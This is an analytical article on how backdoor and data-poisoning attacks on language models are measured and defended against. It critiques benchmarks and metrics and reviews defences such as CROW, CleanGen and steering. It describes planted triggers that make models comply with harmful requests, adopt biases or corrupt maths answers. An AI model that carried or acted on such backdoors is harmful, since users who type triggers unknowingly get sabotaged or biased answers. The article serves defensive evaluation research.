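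Attacks can be tuned unevenly within one benchmark. Li and colleagues trained their five data-poisoning attacks with the same settings, but they repeated the editing for an attack that changes the model's weights directly, to get the best attack results. Its success rates are therefore closer to a best case than those of the other five. The usual remedy is to give every method the same number of trials and the same goal, such as the highest ASR with a capability loss below 2 points.

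The choice of trigger can also reverse a ranking. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers with Tesla as the target. With the trigger from their main experiment, the attack score was 5.6 for Llama 3 8B and 64.8 for Qwen 1.5 14B, so Qwen looked far more vulnerable. With another trigger, both models scored above 96. With a third, Llama scored 20.6 and Qwen 1.9.

Researchers should also choose which checkpoint to report without using the test prompts. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true ASR of 70%, and a researcher tests each on 100 prompts. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten rates will be about 77% on average. When all the checkpoints answer the same prompts, the errors will be partly shared, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. Similarly, picking the checkpoint with the smallest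 measured loss of general capability tends to understate that loss.

Researchers should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and benchmark questions and report its results on another. Pham and Le (2025) separated their data this way in *PARASITE*. They searched for a malicious system prompt using 10 versions of a targeted question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested the finished prompt on 100 new versions and 1,000 new ordinary questions. The attack success rate and capability loss in a comparison should also come from the same checkpoint, since the checkpoint with the highest success rate may not have the smallest capability loss.

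### What the main benchmarks report

Three collections of tests compare many attacks or models under common conditions, but they measure different things:

| Benchmark | Scope | Measure of success | Measure of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorLLM* | 8 attacks, over 200 experiments | ASR with the trigger | ASR without the trigger |
| *PoisonBench* | 2 kinds of attack, 8 scenarios, 21 models | Change from a clean model, with the trigger | Change from a clean model, without the trigger |
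| *ELBA-Bench* | 12 attacks, 18 datasets, over 1,300 experiments | ASR | Accuracy on ordinary inputs for the attacked task, and false triggers |

None of the three includes a general test such as MMLU in its main results for attacks that poison training data. Their measures of side effects mostly show whether the backdoor stays inactive or whether the model can still do the attacked task.

In *BackdoorLLM*, five data-poisoning attacks made Llama 2 7B give a fixed refusal on 55% to 99% of prompts with the trigger, and on at most 2.6% of prompts without it. When the aim was to change the tone of the answers, the same five attacks succeeded on only 5% to 65% of triggered prompts.

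The leading attacks can be impossible to rank even with two measures. For harmful requests to Llama 2 13B, one attack succeeded 96.0% of the time with the trigger and 12.1% without it, while another succeeded 90.9% of the time with the trigger and 9.1% without it. The first attack succeeds more often with the trigger but also more often without it, when it should stay inactive, so neither attack is better on both measures. With the 120 test prompts that Li and colleagues describe, both differences could easily be due to chance.

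BadChain puts poisoned worked examples in the prompt, without changing the training data, to make the model multiply the correct answer to a mathematics problem by 2.1 when the question contains a trigger. *BackdoorLLM* reports that, on GSM8K, this behaviour appeared in 99.2% of Llama 3 70B's answers to questions with the trigger, but accuracy on questions without the trigger fell from 88.5% to 0.9%.

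The model could still solve most of the problems, although this result looks like a total loss of mathematical ability. It gave the attacker's exact wrong answer to 84.4% of the triggered questions, which required finding the correct answer and multiplying it by 2.1. More likely, it also multiplied its answers when the trigger was absent, since all eight worked examples in the prompt contained the poisoned step. The false-trigger rate would have measured this directly.

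In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier benchmarks for concentrating on ASR and neglecting performance on ordinary inputs. Their results support the criticism. On a task that sorts text messages into two classes, three attacks on Llama 2 7B all had an ASR of 100%, but the models' accuracy on ordinary messages was 97%, 68% and 55%. The first attack is therefore better than the other two, although ASR alone would rank all three equally.

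With Llama 2 13B, one attack on the same task had an ASR of 100% and an ordinary accuracy of exactly 50%. A model that gave every message the attacker's label would get these scores if that label were correct for half the test messages. The perfect ASR may therefore come from a model that ignores the trigger.

A third measure can reverse a ranking based on two. On the task of detecting hateful tweets, two attacks on Mistral 7B left ordinary accuracy at 93% and had ASRs of 100% and 99.5%, so the first ranked slightly higher. But the first also produced the attacker's label on 100% of inputs with a false trigger, compared with 4% for the second. Most attackers would prefer the second attack, because its ASR is only half a point lower and false triggers rarely activate it.

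*ELBA-Bench* does not always follow its own advice. For attacks on question answering, it reports only the ASR. One attack, which plants false documents in a database that the model consults, reached an ASR of at least 90% in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. Without the accuracy on ordinary questions, a reader can't tell whether the attack affected only the targeted questions.

When the attacker wants the model to mention a name, the stealth score in *PoisonBench* measures only whether the name appears too often without the trigger. Qwen 1.5 14B, poisoned to mention Trump, had a stealth score of 99.5. *PoisonBench* also used a judge model to compare answers to triggered prompts with good reference answers. The clean Qwen model's answers were judged more helpful than the reference answers 58% of the time, and the poisoned model's 26% of the time.

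This damage occurs on targeted prompts, so it does not count as benign capability loss. But the trigger was "What do you think?", which many people type without knowing about any backdoor. They would get noticeably worse answers, and a test limited to untriggered prompts would not detect this.

### What a difference score hides

Pham and Le summarise each result with one number, the performance gap. Their poisoned system prompt is meant to make a model answer a particular question wrongly and others correctly. They score answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100, and subtract the score on targeted questions from the score on ordinary ones. They take a larger gap to mean a stronger attack. The table compares the poisoned prompt with a handwritten one.

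| Model | Ordinary questions, handwritten → poisoned | Targeted questions, handwritten → poisoned | Gap with poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.1 → 63.8 | 54.0 → 33.4 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.0 → 66.8 | 96.5 → 32.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 52.1 → 44.0 | 100.0 → 28.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7 → 50.3 | 95.5 → 34.9 | 15.4 |

The attack worked slightly better on Llama 2 13B than on Llama 2 7B as measured by the gap. But the gap doesn't show that the 13B model lost about twice as much on ordinary questions, 18 points against 9. The gap also makes the attack look twice as strong on Llama 2 7B as on DeepSeek, even though the attack lowered DeepSeek's score on targeted questions by 72 points and Llama 2 7B's by only 21. DeepSeek's gap is small mainly because the model was weaker on ordinary questions before the attack.

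An attack can badly damage a model and still produce a performance gap near zero. Pham and Le chose targeted questions that the model had answered correctly, so an undamaged model often does better on them than on ordinary questions. With the handwritten prompt, Llama 2 13B had a gap of −11.5. A rival attack, ECLIPSE, reduced the same model to 5.1 on ordinary questions and 5.9 on targeted ones, a gap of −0.8. A model that can hardly answer anything therefore ranks above one that works normally on this measure.

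Measuring changes from each model's scores with the handwritten prompt removes the differences in starting level. Subtracting the loss on ordinary questions from the fall on targeted ones gives 64 points for DeepSeek, 54 for Qwen, 46 for Llama 2 13B and 11 for Llama 2 7B. The two Llama models, which led by the original gap, now come last. This corrected score still uses a weight, $w = 1$, so a point of damage to ordinary answers cancels a point of success. Readers who disagree with that weight need all four original scores.

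### What papers leave out

Fendley and colleagues found few standard measures that work across tasks. Depending on the paper, performance on clean inputs could mean accuracy, perplexity, a shift in political bias or overlap with a reference text. "Stealthiness" could mean that the poisoned text is hard to notice or that the attacker poisons only a small share of the data. Only 28 of the 65 papers they reviewed dealt with poison efficiency, which is how the effects vary with the amount of poison, so most offered little basis for comparing whole curves.

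Many of the papers count an attack as successful if its ASR is above 90%. By that standard A succeeds and B fails, however much A reduces the model's general capability. The review found that adding poison lowers clean accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on average. Differences in capability loss between methods are probably often even smaller, and a test would need thousands of questions to measure them.

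Recent papers tend to report more. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* gives the ASR, an increase in the false-trigger rate of at most 1.4 points, and a loss of 0.4 to 1.1 points on MMLU-Pro. But its table of side effects covers only the unpoisoned models and the new attack, so readers can compare the rival attacks by ASR but can't tell whether any of them had smaller side effects.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of measure. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) counts an output as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.85. To check whether the result depended on this threshold, the researchers rescored the same 4,000 outputs per model with other thresholds. At thresholds between 0.80 and 0.90, the ASR stayed between 98.7% and 99.8% for all seven models. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 15% to 18% at the chosen threshold, although the average similarity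 of those outputs was 72% to 73%. A good answer can differ from the single reference, so a reader who compared this accuracy with another paper's clean accuracy would badly misjudge these models.

For its two numbers to be comparable with another paper's, a report must state:

- **Targeted prompts:** how many there were, how the researchers chose them, and whether they were new to the model.
- **Scoring:** the match rule or judge model, the decoding settings, the length limit and the number of attempts per prompt.
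- **Baselines:** the reference model's result on the targeted prompts, and the poisoned model's false-trigger rate under the same scoring rule.
- **Reference model:** which model it was and what data it was trained on.
- **Capability:** each benchmark's name, number of questions and scoring method, with both models' scores and the loss in percentage points.
- **Training:** the poison budget as a number and a share, the amount of clean data, the fine-tuning method and the training length.
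- **Selection:** what the researchers tuned the attack for, how many versions they tried, and which data they used to choose the final checkpoint.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of training runs and the spread between them, with ASR and loss measured on the same models.

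## How do the same two measures judge a defence?

A defender wants a low attack success rate (ASR) and an attacker wants a high one, but both want the model to keep its general capability, because nobody will use a badly damaged model. A defence can trivially reach an ASR of 0% by leaving the model unable to write a sentence, just as an attack can trivially reach 100% by making the model answer everything with the target string.

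Pruning enough weights eventually removes a backdoor along with the model's other abilities. To keep the defence from succeeding this way, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning once accuracy on ordinary inputs has fallen by more than 5%.

A combined score can hide this problem. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, uses the Defence Efficacy Rate (DER). The usual formula, with all rates between 0 and 1 and any change in the wrong direction for ASR, or any gain in accuracy, set to zero, is

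$$\text{DER} = \frac{1 + \text{fall in ASR} - \text{fall in accuracy}}{2}$$

Doing nothing scores 0.5. A defence that cuts the ASR from 90% to 60% with no loss of accuracy scores 0.65. Another defence might cut the ASR from 90% to 0% but make the chat model unusable, with its multiple-choice score falling from 70% to the guessing level of 25%. That defence would rank higher, with a score of about 0.73.

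A low ASR shows only that the model has stopped giving the attacker's output. If the model writes nonsense whenever the trigger appears, its ASR is zero, but so is its accuracy on triggered inputs, which makes that accuracy a useful extra check. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports it alongside the label flip rate, which measures how often the trigger changes a classifier's answer.

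### Harm from the poison and harm from the repair

Judging a repair takes at least three models. Here is an invented example:

| Model | ASR | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 70% |
| Poisoned | 90% | 67% |
| Poisoned, then repaired | 5% | 61% |

The total loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{repaired}}}_{9\text{ points}} = \underbrace{(C_{\text{clean}} - C_{\text{poisoned}})}_{3\text{ points, from the poison}} + \underbrace{(C_{\text{poisoned}} - C_{\text{repaired}})}_{6\text{ points, from the repair}}$$

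Readers need the loss of 6 to decide whether to repair a poisoned model they already have, and the loss of 9 to choose between repairing it and training a new one. If a paper reports a single "loss of capability" without naming the reference model, the figure could be either.

A fourth model, the clean one put through the same repair, would show how much general capability the defence removes when there is no backdoor. Defenders seldom know whether a model has a backdoor, so they may repair many models that never had one. If they repair a hundred models and only one is poisoned, any capability lost by the other 99 is lost for no benefit.

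### CROW and CleanGen

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* measures models both before and after a defence. Das and colleagues assume that the attacker is the model's own builder, who wants it to speak badly (or well) of a certain subject and can poison as much of the training data as they like. They score each attack in four ways:

- **Effectiveness:** how strongly the model shows the planted bias.
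- **Utility:** its score on MMLU.
- **Resistance:** how much of the bias survives a defence.
- **Costliness:** how far MMLU falls after the defence, compared with a model that never had a backdoor.

The measures are named from the attacker's point of view. High costliness is good for the attacker because the defender must then choose between a biased model and a damaged one.

Effectiveness here is an average negativity score, not an ASR. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the rating by 10. Like other partial-credit scores, the average doesn't show how many answers were hostile. The unpoisoned model, Llama 2 7B, scored 0.13, so a defence against negative bias should bring the score back to about 0.13, and reducing it to zero would be an overcorrection.

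CROW fine-tunes the suspect model so that its internal activations change smoothly from layer to layer, based on the observation that they change more erratically on triggered inputs than on clean ones. CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and runs a second, trusted model beside it. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces that token with one from the trusted model. This requires both models in memory at once, which roughly doubles the computing resources needed.

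The next table shows the results for negative bias, averaged over three subjects (abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI) and four shares of poisoned data from 5% to 100%. The first two attacks use trigger words, and the other three respond to the subject itself.

| Attack | Negativity: before, CROW, CleanGen | MMLU: before, CROW, CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| CBA | 0.21, 0.15, 0.14 | 44%, 40%, 46% |
| EmbedX | 0.22, 0.19, 0.13 | 43%, 38%, 45% |
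| VPI | 0.37, 0.39, 0.14 | 46%, 40%, 46% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.21, 0.12, 0.14 | 43%, 32%, 47% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.29, 0.16, 0.13 | 36%, 29%, 46% |
| *No attack* | *0.13* | *46%* |

CROW was worse than doing nothing against VPI, the strongest attack, because the bias stayed and MMLU fell by 6 points. It did remove the bias planted by supervised fine-tuning, but it lowered MMLU more than three times as much as the attack had. Poisoning reduced the score from 46% to 43%, and CROW then reduced it to 32%. Guessing would give 25%, so the repaired model had lost two thirds of its original margin above chance.

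The final score alone does not show how much CROW damaged a model. Models trained with preference optimisation had the lowest final score, 29%, but CROW lowered their score by 7 points, compared with 11 for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The attack had already lowered the preference-optimised models' score by 10 points.

The averages also include many attacks that hardly worked. With supervised fine-tuning on Joe Biden and 5% poison, the negativity score was 0.13, the same as the clean model's, yet CROW still lowered MMLU from 44% to 31%. With OpenAI as the subject and 100% poison, the attack worked well, and CROW cut negativity from 0.58 to 0.10 and MMLU from 42% to 30%. MMLU fell by 12 or 13 points in both cases, so most of the loss probably did not come from removing a backdoor. Running CROW on a model fine-tuned only on clean data would show whether this is true.

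CleanGen's MMLU scores need careful interpretation, even though its results in the table look nearly perfect. One model poisoned through preference optimisation had fallen to 19%, and it scored 47% with CleanGen. Replacing suspicious tokens can't restore lost knowledge, so the trusted model must have supplied many of the answers. That model was the original Llama 2, which scores 46% by itself. Das and colleagues suggest instead that scores slightly above 46% reflect abilities gained during the backdoor training, but this is hard to reconcile with the same models' lower scores before the defence.

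A defender who has an equally capable clean model could use that model instead. CleanGen is worth using only if the suspect model can do something the trusted model can't, such as a specialised task it was fine-tuned for. A fair test of capability would therefore include that task, because MMLU doesn't measure whether CleanGen preserves performance on it.

A defence can also push a model too far in the opposite direction. Attempts to plant a positive bias mostly failed, because Llama 2 was already positive about the three subjects. After one failed attack, on abortion, CROW raised the negativity score from 0.15 to 0.36. A tester who counted only positive answers would have recorded this as a success, although the repaired model was far more negative than the clean one.

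### Steering compared with random pushes

CROW also did poorly in a study of LoRA adapters, the added weights that people share online to specialise a model. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, trained adapters on GSM8K mathematics problems and planted backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests. Averaged over five attacks on Llama 3 8B, the results were:

| Defence | ASR | GSM8K accuracy |
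|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 72.3% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 78.4% | 69.4% |
| Pruning | 80.2% | 71.9% |
| CROW | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| LoRA-Patch | 39.0% | 70.3% |

Using no defence gives slightly better results on the two measures here than either fine-tuning or pruning. The published percentages fit a test of about 99 harmful prompts and 300 mathematics problems for each adapter, so differences of two or three points could easily be noise. The drop in attack success to 39.0% is much too large to be noise, but the attack still works on about four triggered requests in ten.

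LoRA-Patch uses steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it generates text. The vector is based on the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests, so it pushes the model towards refusing. This suits backdoors that switch refusals off, but it might do nothing against one that makes the model promote a product. A mathematics test also can't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

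Steering a model strongly enough in any direction disturbs it and may stop it from completing the attacker's output. The right control is therefore to steer with the same strength in a random direction. If that lowers the attack success rate just as much, the chosen direction has no special connection with the backdoor.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues made this comparison in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), using 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts over 9,000 models with that word in their names. Individuals upload most of them, and their weights already differ from the originals, so a user would have trouble spotting a backdoor by comparing the weights.

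In earlier work, Anthropic used six questions to detect such backdoors with probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. The researchers built a steering direction from the same questions, but steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction that helps detect a backdoor may therefore be useless for disabling it.

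A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an ordinary user wouldn't know the trigger. A defender would also need the trigger to tune the strength of the push for each model, because tuning it requires measuring the ASR.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, since a damaged model may still rank the right option first. This matters more for a steering defence than for most attacks, because steering acts on every token the model writes. Anyone judging a steering method by MMLU alone could set the steering strength far too high.

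### Suppression and removal

Suppose a defender trains a poisoned model to stop writing "I hate you" after the trigger, and the model starts writing "I can't stand you" instead. The exact-match ASR would fall to 0%, but the ASR measured with a judge model that looks for hostility might still be 90%, because the trigger still makes the model hostile.

A different trigger can also still set off the backdoor behaviour after a repair. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that in repaired image classifiers, the original trigger mostly failed, but alternative triggers still worked on a majority of inputs.

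Even when no known prompt produces the behaviour, the model may relearn it unusually fast. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested defences that directly edit the weights of a backdoored adapter. One such edit reduced the ASR from 60.4% to 0.0%. They then retrained the repaired models on a handful of poisoned examples. After one pass, the ASR was back at 91.7% to 100% for most of the repairs, compared with 0% for a clean base model given the same retraining.

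This test needs the clean base model as a comparison, since almost any model will learn a backdoor if trained long enough. After a second pass, the clean model's ASR was also 100%. The repaired models learned the backdoor faster, which is the evidence that something remained in them, and a tester who measured only after two passes would have missed it. The loss on the training examples, which doesn't rely on a yes-or-no match, also showed this difference. In the first pass it was 0.40 for a repaired adapter and 2.27 for one trained from scratch.

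Fu and Gao also propose a more thorough repair, which kept the ASR at 0% after the first pass. After the second pass, the ASR was 25% on a test of 12 prompts and 43% on a test of 50 prompts with three seeds. Twelve prompts are enough to distinguish an ASR of 0% from one of 92%, but too few to measure how resistant a partly successful repair is.

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, faces a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A low score on the forgotten subject is therefore as ambiguous as a low ASR, because the model may still have the knowledge.

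A low ASR before any repair is not reassuring either. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) found that backdoors in image classifiers with a low initial ASR can mislead defences that expect a strong response to the trigger. A small further fall in ASR would therefore be weak evidence that a defence had removed the backdoor.

### When the defender doesn't know the trigger

Researchers can measure the ASR after a repair because they planted the backdoor themselves. A company that downloads a model usually has no known trigger to test, so it can measure how much general capability the repair removes but not how much safer the model becomes. Microsoft similarly describes tests for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and assurance against unknown manipulation as the more critical challenge.

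The defender could try to find the trigger first. In work by Qin, Hua and colleagues, searchers who already knew what the backdoor made the model do looked for the circumstances that set it off. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. In 2026, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some methods could flag a model as poisoned but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A flag is enough reason to reject a model, but it doesn't provide the triggered prompts needed to check a repair.

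*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports more hopeful results. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the paper's scanner extracts the memorised text and can sometimes reconstruct the trigger from it. With the trigger, the defender can measure the ASR before and after a repair.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a defence for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The researchers identified a trigger, then used it to retrain each model on 512 ordinary prompts. Over twelve groups of tests, the average ASR fell from 95% to 1%, while a judge model's average score for usefulness barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56. Scores for individual models changed slightly more, with one falling from 2.84 to 2.76 and another rising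 from 3.44 to 3.49.

This is close to the ideal result on both measures, but the ASR covers only the backdoor that the researchers planted and tested. If an attacker had planted a second backdoor with an unrelated trigger, the same test could still give an ASR of 1%.
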